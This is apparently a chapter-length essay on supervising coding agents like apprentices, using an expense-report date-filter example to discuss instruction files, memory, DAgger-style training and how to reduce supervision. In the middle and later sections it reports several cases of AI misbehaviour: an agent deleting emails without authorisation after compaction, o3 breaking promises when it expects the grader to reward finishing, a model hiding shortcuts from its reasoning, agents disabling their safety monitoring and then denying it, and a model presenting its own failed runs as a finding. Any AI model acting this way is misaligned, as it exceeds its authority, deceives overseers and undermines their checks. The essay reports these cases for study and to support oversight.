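> This is approved. Accounts uses this list to put each cost in the month when the employee spent the money, so anything that groups costs by month should use `receipt_date`. Anything about how long a claim has been waiting should still use `submitted_date`.

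The message gives the agent a fact about the accounts office that isn't in the code, and its last sentence limits where the rule applies. It doesn't explain why the old code was wrong, because the agent can already see the difference. She could leave the reason out if the agent had no more work to do with dates after the filter.

At step 22 the agent finds 14 reports from 2018 that have no receipt date. The project's instructions require every report to appear under some month. Using the submission date would meet that requirement and pass the tests, but a meal from late January could end up in February. The agent points this out and asks what to do.

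The supervisor doesn't know either, so she phones the accounts office. The clerk wants the 14 reports in a separate group marked "No receipt date" so he can look up the paper copies. She tells the agent this and explains that the clerk wants it done this way because a wrong month is harder for him to spot than a missing one.

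## Making corrections last and reducing supervision

The agent adds the "No receipt date" group, runs the tests and finishes shortly after step 40. Its context now contains everything the supervisor taught it, but a new session will start without that context. If she asks for monthly totals next week, the agent may well add up the costs by submission date. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites evidence that coding agents lose a project's conventions between sessions and repeat known mistakes.

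There are three ways to keep a correction:

| | What it stores | When it reaches the agent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Rules for one project, usually written by a person | At the start of every session | Nobody updates it, its rules conflict, or the agent doesn't follow it |
| Memory system | Notes from earlier sessions | When a search matches them to the new task | The search misses a note or finds an outdated one |
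| Training | Changes to the model's weights | It is always present | Nobody can edit a single rule, and a new model won't have it |

### Losing a correction during a session

A correction can disappear before the session ends, when the harness replaces a full context with a summary. Developers call this *compaction*.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it received a message to continue that didn't authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

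That agent used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, agents had to follow three rules against cheating while rebuilding a program without seeing its source code. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Yet compacting more often hardly changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a supervisor who looked only at the scores wouldn't notice the loss. In real sessions from SWE-chat, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

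Salle and colleagues note that an agent can recover lost facts about its work by rereading its files, but a rule that the user typed may exist only in the conversation. Such rules should therefore be stored elsewhere. Wang and colleagues built a program that collects them and adds them to each summary. More than 90% of the rules then survived, compared with an average of 17% under ordinary compaction. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Codex puts its initial context back after compaction, which should protect an instruction file but not a correction typed at step 14. The date-filter job probably fits in one context, but on a longer job the supervisor should repeat her most important rules after each compaction.

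### Instruction files

An instruction file is a text file in the project's folder, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. Some harnesses also accept files in subfolders. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Mistral Vibe and OpenCode load a subfolder's file only when the agent reads something in that subfolder, so a rule about one part of the program doesn't take up space in every session.

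More than 60,000 public projects have instruction files for agents, but these may not help agents solve more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 138 tasks from 12 projects.

| Instruction file | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the project's developers | +2.4 points (p = 0.21) | Up to 19% higher |
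| Written by a model | −2 points (p = 0.37) | 23% higher on average |

Either change in tasks solved could be due to chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the models'. The agents generally followed the instructions. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Overviews of the project's layout, which most of the files contained, didn't help agents find the right code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend including only what the agent can't learn from the project, such as unusual conventions.

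Their tests checked whether the agent had solved the task, which may miss the benefit the supervisor wants most. A filter on the submission date also passes the tests. For her, the file is worthwhile if it stops the agent making that mistake again, even if the agent solves no more tasks.

Instruction files also go out of date because nobody has to update them when the code changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining them like program settings. It describes a review tool whose heading no longer gave the correct number of active rules.

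Old and new rules can conflict too. The expense-report project's instructions require every report to appear under some month, but the clerk has just asked for a group with no month. If the supervisor adds the new rule and leaves the old one in place, the next agent will have to guess which to follow.

### Stored rules that agents don't follow

A memory system saves notes from earlier sessions and searches them when a new task begins. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared one such system, Mem0, with simpler ways of reusing corrections. The study took corrections from one person's real coding sessions over about two months, then gave six models 19 tasks to which 29 of the person's preferences applied. One preference might be to delete temporary files before finishing.

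| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with conditions, plus checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Even with all 29 rules in the context, the agents broke nearly half of them. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it. Selecting the relevant rules made no difference here, though it might with several hundred. The big improvement came from stating when each rule applied and checking whether the agent had followed it.

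A larger test with simulated users suggests that checking helps. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in 55.5% of rounds when it received the relevant rules as text, and in 39.2% when Zhou and colleagues' system also checked its work. The second rate is still high, which is another reason to back up a note with an automatic test.

The system also decides whether to store each correction, because some apply only to the current task. For each one it keeps, it records the behaviour the user wants, where the rule applies, and any conditions or exceptions. These are also sensible things to include when writing rules by hand.

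### Notes that go out of date

A stored note can become wrong without anyone contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions breaking a leg. An assistant that still recommends a cycling route has found the old note but hasn't connected it with the injury. The best model correctly answered only 55.2% of the questions about 400 such situations. Models often found the newer information but didn't act on it.

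The examples came from everyday conversation, but the same thing could happen at the firm. If the accounts office started assigning costs by approval date, someone might mention the new procedure without realising that it affected a note about receipt dates.

How recent a note looks can also affect whether a model follows it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models an outdated note together with the correct current value. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored the outdated note when it was plain, but followed it at least 94% of the time in the two versions that made it look most convincingly recent. Leading agents use far larger models, so these rates may not apply to them. Still, it is safer to date a rule by when somebody last confirmed it than by when the file was last saved.

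When Hu and Ramachandran resolved the conflict beforehand and gave the models only the result, all four were almost always right. That is a good reason to replace an outdated rule instead of adding a newer one beside it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) likewise found that editing a false claim in an agent's notes worked better than retracting it in conversation.

Agents can also damage good notes by rewriting them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) started with 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. The model then updated its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solution available every time. After ten rounds, it solved 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

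Newer models that controlled their own notes improved at first and then got worse:

| Model | No notes | Best result with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 still scored 8 points above its result without notes, although Zhang and colleagues describe every model as falling to or below that level. The notes did the most harm when rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied or merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle. Keeping the original records worked about as well as the summaries, or better. The supervisor should therefore keep the original wording of each correction and not let the agent rewrite the whole file after every job.

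### Why training on corrections can beat training on demonstrations

Training puts a lesson into the model's weights, so the harness doesn't have to load it. The simplest method is to train the model on recordings of an expert at work. But an expert rarely opens the wrong file or builds on a faulty edit, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. After one mistake, the model may face a situation its training never covered and is then likely to make another.

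Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast such errors can build up. Their analysis uses these terms:

- A *state* is the situation in which the learner chooses an action. For an agent, that is the goal and the trajectory so far.
- T is the number of steps in the task.
- ε is the average chance that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, measured in states that the expert reaches.
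- J is the expected total cost of the task, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Here, a wasted step costs 1 and a useful one costs 0.

For a learner trained only on demonstrations,

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The learner has roughly a chance ε of going wrong at each of T steps, so its chance of going wrong at some point is at most about Tε. In the worst case, it then wastes every remaining step, which can be almost T steps. The expected number of wasted steps can therefore be on the order of T²ε.

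Their alternative is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert does some tasks, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner attempts tasks itself. The expert may take some of the steps, but fewer in each round.
3. For every state reached in those attempts, the expert records what he would have done.
4. The learner trains on all the data so far and goes back to step 2.

The new limit is

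J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a constant

Here ε′ is the lowest average error rate the learner could achieve on the states collected during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If the expert can repair any mistake in a few steps, u is small and the limit grows roughly in proportion to Tε′, but u may be as large as T when one mistake can ruin the whole task, and the advantage then disappears.

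For a 40-step task with an error rate of 1%, the limits are:

| Training | Most extra steps wasted |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 40² × 0.01 = 16 |
| DAgger, u = 1 | 1 × 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, plus the constant |
| DAgger, u = 5 | 5 × 40 × 0.01 = 2, plus the constant |
| DAgger, u = 40 | 40 × 40 × 0.01 = 16, plus the constant |

These figures are upper limits, so the actual number of mistakes may be lower. Ross and colleagues cite a prediction task on which errors do build up quickly, and their formula for it gives about 6.4 mistakes, well below 16. The DAgger limit also assumes many rounds of training, unlimited examples in each round and a strongly convex measure of error, which training a large neural network doesn't guarantee. The table uses 1% for both ε and ε′, although the states a learner's own actions lead to may be harder to handle.

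The supervisor's correction at step 13 is the kind of data DAgger collects, because it shows what to do in a situation the agent actually reached.

### Training agents on corrections

Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Memento No More*, used a related method to train written hints into Llama-3.1-70B. After a first round on general instructions, they repeated the following steps twice:

1. The agent attempted tasks without hints, and the researchers looked for recurring mistakes.
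2. For each type of mistake, they wrote a short hint, such as a reminder to remove duplicate institutions from an answer.
3. A second model found the steps where the agent had made that mistake.
4. The agent's own model tried those steps again with the hint in its context.
5. Training adjusted the weights so that the model would act the same way without the hint.

If θ is the old weights, θ′ the new ones, s the state, a the action and h the hint, the aim of the last step is

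π_θ′(a | s) ≈ π_θ(a | s, h)

The researchers needed only 36 corrective hints for ToolQA, a set of questions that require searching databases, and 24 for OfficeBench, a set of office tasks.

| Llama-3.1-70B | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All hints in the context | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| Only the hints for that type of task | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| After training, with no hints | 97.9% | 90.3% |

Training the agent clearly beat putting all the hints in its context, but beat supplying the right hints at the right time by only about one point. On ToolQA question types missing from its training, the trained agent scored 86.4%, compared with 74.7% for the untrained agent with all the hints. Its general mathematics and coding scores did not fall. The researchers did not test whether it would keep these skills after learning a second set of tasks. Losing old skills while learning new ones, known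 as *catastrophic forgetting*, is a long-standing problem in training neural networks.

In *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025), GPT-4o taught a small model, Llama3-8B, to do household tasks in ALFWorld by correcting its actions when it failed. During training, GPT-4o could see information hidden from the student, such as where a mug was. The student's success rate rose from 65.7% to 91.0% after one round of training, fell to 83.6% after the second and reached 91.8% after the third. Without the hidden information, GPT-4o succeeded 65.7% of the time.

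The corrections worked only if the student could have found the right action for itself. "Go to shelf 3" doesn't help a student that can't know the mug is there, whereas "look where people usually keep mugs" also works in another kitchen. When the teacher relied too heavily on what only it could see, the student's success rate was about 5%. Similarly, a stored rule that listed the 14 old reports by number wouldn't help with a fifteenth report that had no receipt date.

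Corrections also help in training coding agents. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on software tasks, with a larger model taking a shrinking share of the turns. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, compared with 23.4% after training on demonstrations alone, and the 4-billion-parameter model solved 27.3%, compared with 22.9%. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had the expert take over partway through the student's attempt and finish the job. This improved their two models' results by a relative 14% and 13%. They also had to remove some successful attempts that contained long repetitive loops, because training on them made the student worse.

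Training a model to follow one firm's date convention is rarely worth the trouble, even for a supervisor who has the means to do it. If the accounts office changed its procedure, she would have to train the model again, whereas editing a line in a file takes a minute.

### When to supervise less

In 1976, David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible and stepped in when the child got stuck. Wood's later work turned this into a rule for *contingent* help, which increases after a failure and decreases after a success.

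With an agent whose weights are fixed, a success is only evidence of how well this model, with these notes, does this type of task. The supervisor needs more of that evidence than she might expect. Suppose the agent fails a share f of tasks. The chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is

(1 − f)ⁿ

For 30 tasks, this chance drops to 5% when f is 0.095. So after 30 tasks without a failure, she can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. This upper limit is approximately 3/n.

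| Tasks without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

This calculation assumes that the tasks are similar, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that the supervisor notices every failure. If she notices only half of them, the limit after 30 apparently clean tasks is 19%.

The approximation leads to a rule for reducing supervision, which nobody has tested. Let L be the loss from a failure that supervision would have prevented, and c the time that supervision takes per task. Supervising less is worthwhile if (3/n)·L is less than c, which means

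n > 3L / c

She should count each type of task separately, much as Weber and Taneja's design grants independence one skill at a time. A task counts as clean if she found nothing to correct. With invented figures in minutes, her table might be:

| Type of task | L | c | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how a page looks | 10 | 5 | More than 6 |
| Filters and totals for accounts | 60 | 5 | More than 36 |
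| Changing the function that payroll calls | 480 | 5 | More than 288 |

She will never ask for 288 changes to the payroll function, so the agent will always need her approval to change it. For filters and totals, she can eventually stop approving the first edit and read only the finished changes. She should still pick about one job in five at random and check it thoroughly. Otherwise, she will stop noticing silent defects and her record will look better than it should.

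After a failure, the supervisor should return to closer supervision for that type of task. One failure in 30 tasks raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 9.5% to about 15%. She should also find out whether the cause affects other types of task. A missing rule in the instruction file might affect them, but a mistyped column heading probably wouldn't.

Supervision should resume when the model version changes, even if nothing has gone wrong, because the record is the old model's. Notes and settings that suit one model may not suit another. Alakuijala and colleagues tuned their written hints separately for each model. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, removing the model's earlier reasoning before compaction lowered GPT-5.4's score on one set of tasks from 59% to 43%, but didn't lower Claude Opus 4.6's. To test the new model without repeating every old job, the supervisor can restore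 a copy of the project from before a few past corrections, give the model the same requests with the current notes, and see whether it makes the old mistakes. She should run the same test after a major change to the harness, the instruction file or the firm's procedures.

### The stored rule for the date filter

Once the filter is finished, the supervisor writes this in the project's instruction file:

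> **Dates in expense reports (last confirmed with accounts in December 2026)**
>
> Use `receipt_date` to filter or group costs by month, because accounts puts each cost in the month when the employee spent the money. Use `submitted_date` for anything about how long a claim has been waiting. If a report has no receipt date, put it in a group marked "No receipt date" rather than using another date, because the clerk needs to look up the paper copy. Convert dates from before 2021 with `dates.py`. Test every new filter or total on a report whose two dates fall in different months and on a report with no receipt date.

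She leaves out the agent's mistake at step 13, which a later agent doesn't need to know about, and the layout of the five files, which it can see for itself. She also adds "or under 'No receipt date'" to the old instruction that every report must appear under a month.

She puts the payroll warning in a comment directly above the function in `reports.py`, where an agent reading the code will see it. She also adds a test that fails if the structure of the function's output changes, and keeps the setting that requires her approval for edits to `reports.py`.

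The following week, she opens a new session and asks for monthly totals. The agent reads the instruction file and proposes totals by `receipt_date`, with a separate line for the 14 reports that have no receipt date. She still reads its first edit before it runs. She had to correct the date filter, so that task doesn't count as clean, and her record of clean tasks for filters and totals starts at zero.

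## Where an agent is not like an apprentice

Much of the advice so far relies on assumptions that hold in a tailor's shop. The master sews better than the apprentice, good work shows that the apprentice has learned something, and the apprentice knows which drawers he mustn't open. When one of these assumptions is false for an agent, some of the advice no longer applies. Stored notes and training partly solve the best-known difference, an agent's lack of lasting memory, but the other differences are harder to fix.

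### When the agent is more skilled

The supervisor of a leading agent often can't do the work they assign, whereas a master tailor can do everything he asks of an apprentice. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in November 2026 after finding it with the company's model Claude. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and steered the work to a setting where they might do so again. Claude then found many of the decisive steps, in a branch of mathematics that Alpöge says he has not mastered. He published the proof before he fully understood the mathematics around it.

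He could do this because the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an independent check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors. People could therefore confirm the result long before they could follow it. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers, but two days after the announcement it was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen statements that it didn't prove in ordinary mathematical language, although the Lean proof is complete.

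Showing such an agent how to do the work may add nothing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of a model. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to do the same job, and the researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

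Another test seems to show the opposite. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The results may differ partly because the earlier test compared agents with a day of human work, while this one compared them with a finished research paper. A supervisor who hears that agents are better than people at a task should therefore ask how long the people had to do it.

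An agent's skill at one task also predicts its skill at others less reliably than an apprentice's does. A master who has seen a tailor's apprentice cut a coat can assume the apprentice can sew on a button. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model had the highest overall score on an index of many tests but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

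The index comes from Epoch AI, a research group that has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the group's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the marks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

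*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports such a failure in an earlier round of the same tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

A supervisor can therefore stop demonstrating where the agent is clearly better, but she still has to decide what the work is for and whether the result makes sense. Suppose the agent proposes reorganising the database in a way she has never seen, to make the monthly totals load faster. She can't judge the design, but she can try it on a copy, time the page before and after, and check whether last month's totals have changed. Asking the agent whether its design is better than her old one would be a poor substitute for these checks, given the preference Hong found.

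The apprenticeship model can accommodate a supervisor who sometimes struggles with the task. Schoenfeld was useful to his students even when he struggled with a problem, because he knew enough mathematics to tell when an approach was going nowhere. A supervisor who can neither follow an agent's work nor test the result can't help in a comparable way.

### Learning the lesson or pleasing the grader

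When an apprentice has set ten collars well, the master concludes that he can set collars. An agent with the same record may instead have learned to aim for whatever the *grader* approves. The grader is the automatic system that scores a model's outputs during training. As long as it rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell from the results whether the agent has learned to do the job properly or to satisfy the grader.

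Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had made a promise to a supervisor and had to choose between keeping it and finishing the task.
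4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

If G is the belief that the grader rewards finishing and H the belief that it rewards honesty, the measure is

gap = P(breaks promise | G) − P(breaks promise | H)

A model that followed only its developer's wishes would keep its promise more often under G, when it believes the leadership wants honesty, so its gap would be negative. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from two points in one training run.

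| Version of o3 | Breaks promise under G | Breaks promise under H | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when it believed that honesty earned the reward, and mostly dishonest when it believed the opposite. The researchers also varied the models' beliefs about minor style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, on 14 sets of coding tasks. The models generally became more likely to side with the grader as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' choices changed comparatively little, so more training didn't simply make them more obedient to everyone.

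These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the released model may behave better. The trend also varied from task to task. Still, the finding weakens one of the main reasons for reducing supervision. The rule in the previous section counts tasks without a failure, so it is reliable only if the agent works equally well whether or not it expects a check. If the agent works better when it expects one, its record will overstate how well it works when it doesn't.

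The supervisor should therefore wait until the agent has finished its jobs before choosing which ones to check, and keep at least one test hidden from it. Her instruction file tells every agent which two kinds of report to test on, so an agent that aimed only to pass could write code that handles little else. She can keep a third report outside the project, perhaps with a receipt from December and a submission date in January, and use it to test the finished page.

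An agent's own account of its work may not reveal a problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but that doesn't mean it took 61% fewer, because the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

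A supervisor's sharp message can't have quite this effect unless somebody later trains a model on her corrections. If she criticises an agent for saying "I skipped the slow test", the training may teach the model to leave the sentence out. She should object to the skipped test and say that she wants to hear about such things.

Human learners also work toward whatever is being judged, and a master who praises neat stitching may get neat stitching on a badly cut coat. In a workshop, a customer eventually wears the coat and finds out whether it fits. The clerk in the accounts office similarly puts the figures to use every month when he assigns the costs. Asking him whether they were right gives the supervisor evidence that doesn't come from the tests or the agent.

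### The limits of authority

An apprentice tidying the workshop doesn't throw away the account book, even if nobody mentions it, because he knows whose it is and what would happen if it disappeared.

Agents don't reliably make this kind of distinction. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Two cases don't show how often this happens, and without an explanation it's hard to know what wording would have prevented the behaviour.

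The problem goes beyond forgotten rules, because every instruction gives a goal and leaves most of its limits unstated. People fill in those limits from what they know about their position. Suppose the supervisor writes, "Clear up anything that slows the tests down." The slowest test may be the one that protects the payroll function, and deleting it would meet the request as written. An agent might also treat the setting that requires her approval as something to clear up, if that setting is stored in the project's folder.

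She can make the instruction safer by adding limits: "Don't delete or weaken any test, and don't change any permissions." But she would have to think of every limit in advance, and agents break rules that they have clearly received. Taking away access is more reliable because it restricts the agent however it interprets her words. She can give it a database account that can read reports but not change them, and keep the approval settings and the log of its actions where it can't edit them.

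Apprentices also overstep, and a sensible master locks the cash box. Lasting damage was rare among the complaints about coding agents in an earlier section, so the supervisor doesn't need to restrict everything an agent can access. But she can't expect the agent's good sense to protect whatever she leaves unrestricted.

### Belonging to a trade

Jean Lave, whose study of tailors inspired cognitive apprenticeship, later argued that teaching methods were not central to learning. In *Situated Learning* (1991), she and Etienne Wenger described learning as part of joining a *community of practice*, a group of people who do the same work and share ways of doing it. Newcomers begin with small but real jobs at the edge of the group. They pick up how its members talk, what they complain about and what they consider a botched job.

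In one of the book's examples, apprenticeship failed because some apprentice butchers in supermarkets worked at a wrapping machine in a separate room. They couldn't watch experienced butchers cut meat, so they had little chance to learn the trade. A coding agent is usually in the same position. It sees the firm's files but almost nothing of the people who use them, so it doesn't hear the clerk complain that a January lunch has appeared under February.

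Some of what it misses may be hard to write down at all. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up this problem in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, along a curve that keeps the bicycle up. In simplified physics, if θ is the angle of lean, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, the required curvature is

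κ = g · tan θ / v²

A cyclist going twice as fast needs to turn only a quarter as sharply to balance the same lean. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

Much of what the supervisor failed to tell the agent could be put into words. She could explain the receipt date in one sentence once she thought of it. The clerk's preference for a missing month over a wrong one was slightly harder to uncover. He would probably never have listed it as a requirement, but he knew the answer as soon as she asked. Knowing whether a page will feel right to the people who use it every day is harder to explain, more like knowing how to ride a bicycle.

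Language models can get around part of Polanyi's problem because they can learn from examples without being given a rule. Nobody has fully written down what makes a program read naturally to other programmers, yet models learned to write such programs from millions of examples. There are far fewer examples of a single firm's habits, and even many examples of a house style may not be enough. Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one. The model produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a designer at Epoch produced a simple one.

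One chart is limited evidence, but the researchers saw the same weakness more generally in tasks that required learning patterns from examples. They also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first attempt, which suggests that the limit of what a model can learn from examples is moving.

For now, writing everything down only works for knowledge the supervisor can put into words. For the rest, she can give the agent more contact with the practice itself. It can show the clerk a draft of the page, ask him about awkward reports one by one, and save what he says. This is slower than a written brief, but it resembles how a newcomer learns the same things.

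### How the master stays skilled

A master tailor keeps practising his craft as he teaches, by demonstrating difficult seams, spotting faults and sometimes unpicking a sleeve to show what went wrong. Someone who supervises an agent may go for months without writing a filter herself. She could gradually lose the ability to tell whether the agent's filters are correct, which she needs in order to supervise it well.

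The closest experiment is about gaining a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), published by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. That half finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. On a quiz afterwards, they averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor most needs.

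Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who handed it the whole job typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or checked their understanding scored 65% or more. But participants chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

Experienced people may keep some skills better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 747 with less automation than usual. The pilots could still handle the aircraft mostly well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If programming is similar, the supervisor will still be able to write a loop in five years, but she is more likely to lose her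 understanding of how the expense-report program fits together.

The rule in the previous section therefore leaves out a drawback of handing over more work. The supervisor saves time, but she loses some of the practice that the work gave her. She could do an occasional job herself, or sketch her own solution before reading the agent's. When the agent uses a method she doesn't know, she can ask it to explain the method before she approves the edit. Nobody has tested whether these habits preserve a supervisor's skill.

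The supervisor doesn't have to preserve all of her skills. She can forget how to write a database query, as long as she can still notice when its result is wrong. Tailors stopped weaving their own cloth long ago but can still recognize bad cloth.

### One supervisor and many agents

A master teaches a few apprentices, who work at about his own pace. One person can start a dozen agents before lunch. Let w be the time an agent works before it needs its supervisor, and a the time she then spends on it. The number of agents she can keep busy is

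N = (w + a) / a

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied the control of robots, called this number *fan-out* in 2003. If an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of her attention, N is 5. If a new model does the same work in 10 minutes, N falls to 3. In both cases she gets through 12 jobs an hour, because each takes 5 minutes of her time. Once she is fully occupied, faster agents don't increase the output. If she needs 2 extra minutes per job to remember what the agent was doing, she gets through only between 8 and 9 jobs an hour.

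A supervisor can get more done only by reducing *a*, and it is tempting to do that by reading less carefully. The one planned stop at the first edit is also harder to maintain when five agents are running, because each stop interrupts the reading of another agent's work.

Apprentices differ from one another, which helps a master notice their mistakes. If each of five apprentices independently has an even chance of misunderstanding "date", the chance that all five get it wrong is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and disagreement between them would normally alert him. Five copies of one model with the same notes are much more likely to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where the copies always give the same answer, the chance that all five are wrong is 50%, and there is no disagreement to alert the supervisor. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and the supervisor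 would learn more from a test or a different model.

The same uniformity helps when she corrects them. A master has to explain the receipt date to each apprentice, but a line she adds to the instruction file reaches all five agents in their next sessions.

### Contractor, new colleague or autopilot

Other analogies avoid some of these problems. Each would lead the supervisor to handle the date filter differently:

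| Picture of the agent | Before the job | During the job | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | Shows a similar filter | Stops the first edit and corrects it | Saves the lesson and supervises a little less |
| Contractor | Writes a specification and acceptance tests | Leaves it alone | Accepts the work or sends it back |
| New colleague | Explains how the firm and its accounts office work | Answers questions | Reviews the work as she would anyone's |
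| Autopilot | Sets limits and decides when to take over | Watches the instruments | Reads the log and practises doing without it |

Clients often hire contractors who are more skilled than they are, so the contractor comparison still fits when an agent outperforms its supervisor. It also emphasises a clear specification and a firm test of the result. However, many agents still don't produce work that a client would pay for. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt real freelance projects, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of the projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. The projects include architecture and video, so the rate for ordinary programming may be much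 higher. Hong found that two Claude models had reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

Comparing an agent to a contractor works least well when the client doesn't know what to specify. A good contractor who builds software for accounts offices would ask which date the clerk uses, partly to protect his reputation. An agent may choose one without asking and deliver a filter that meets the written specification.

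Comparing the agent to a new colleague deals with this better. Like a newly hired programmer, a leading coding agent is competent but knows nothing about the firm. A new hire needs background and someone to ask, but doesn't need a lesson on writing filters. In Epoch's October tests, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about the same context as a new hire, along with its own workspace and Google account. It then had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, with no human help, so the results probably understate what the models could do with a colleague nearby.

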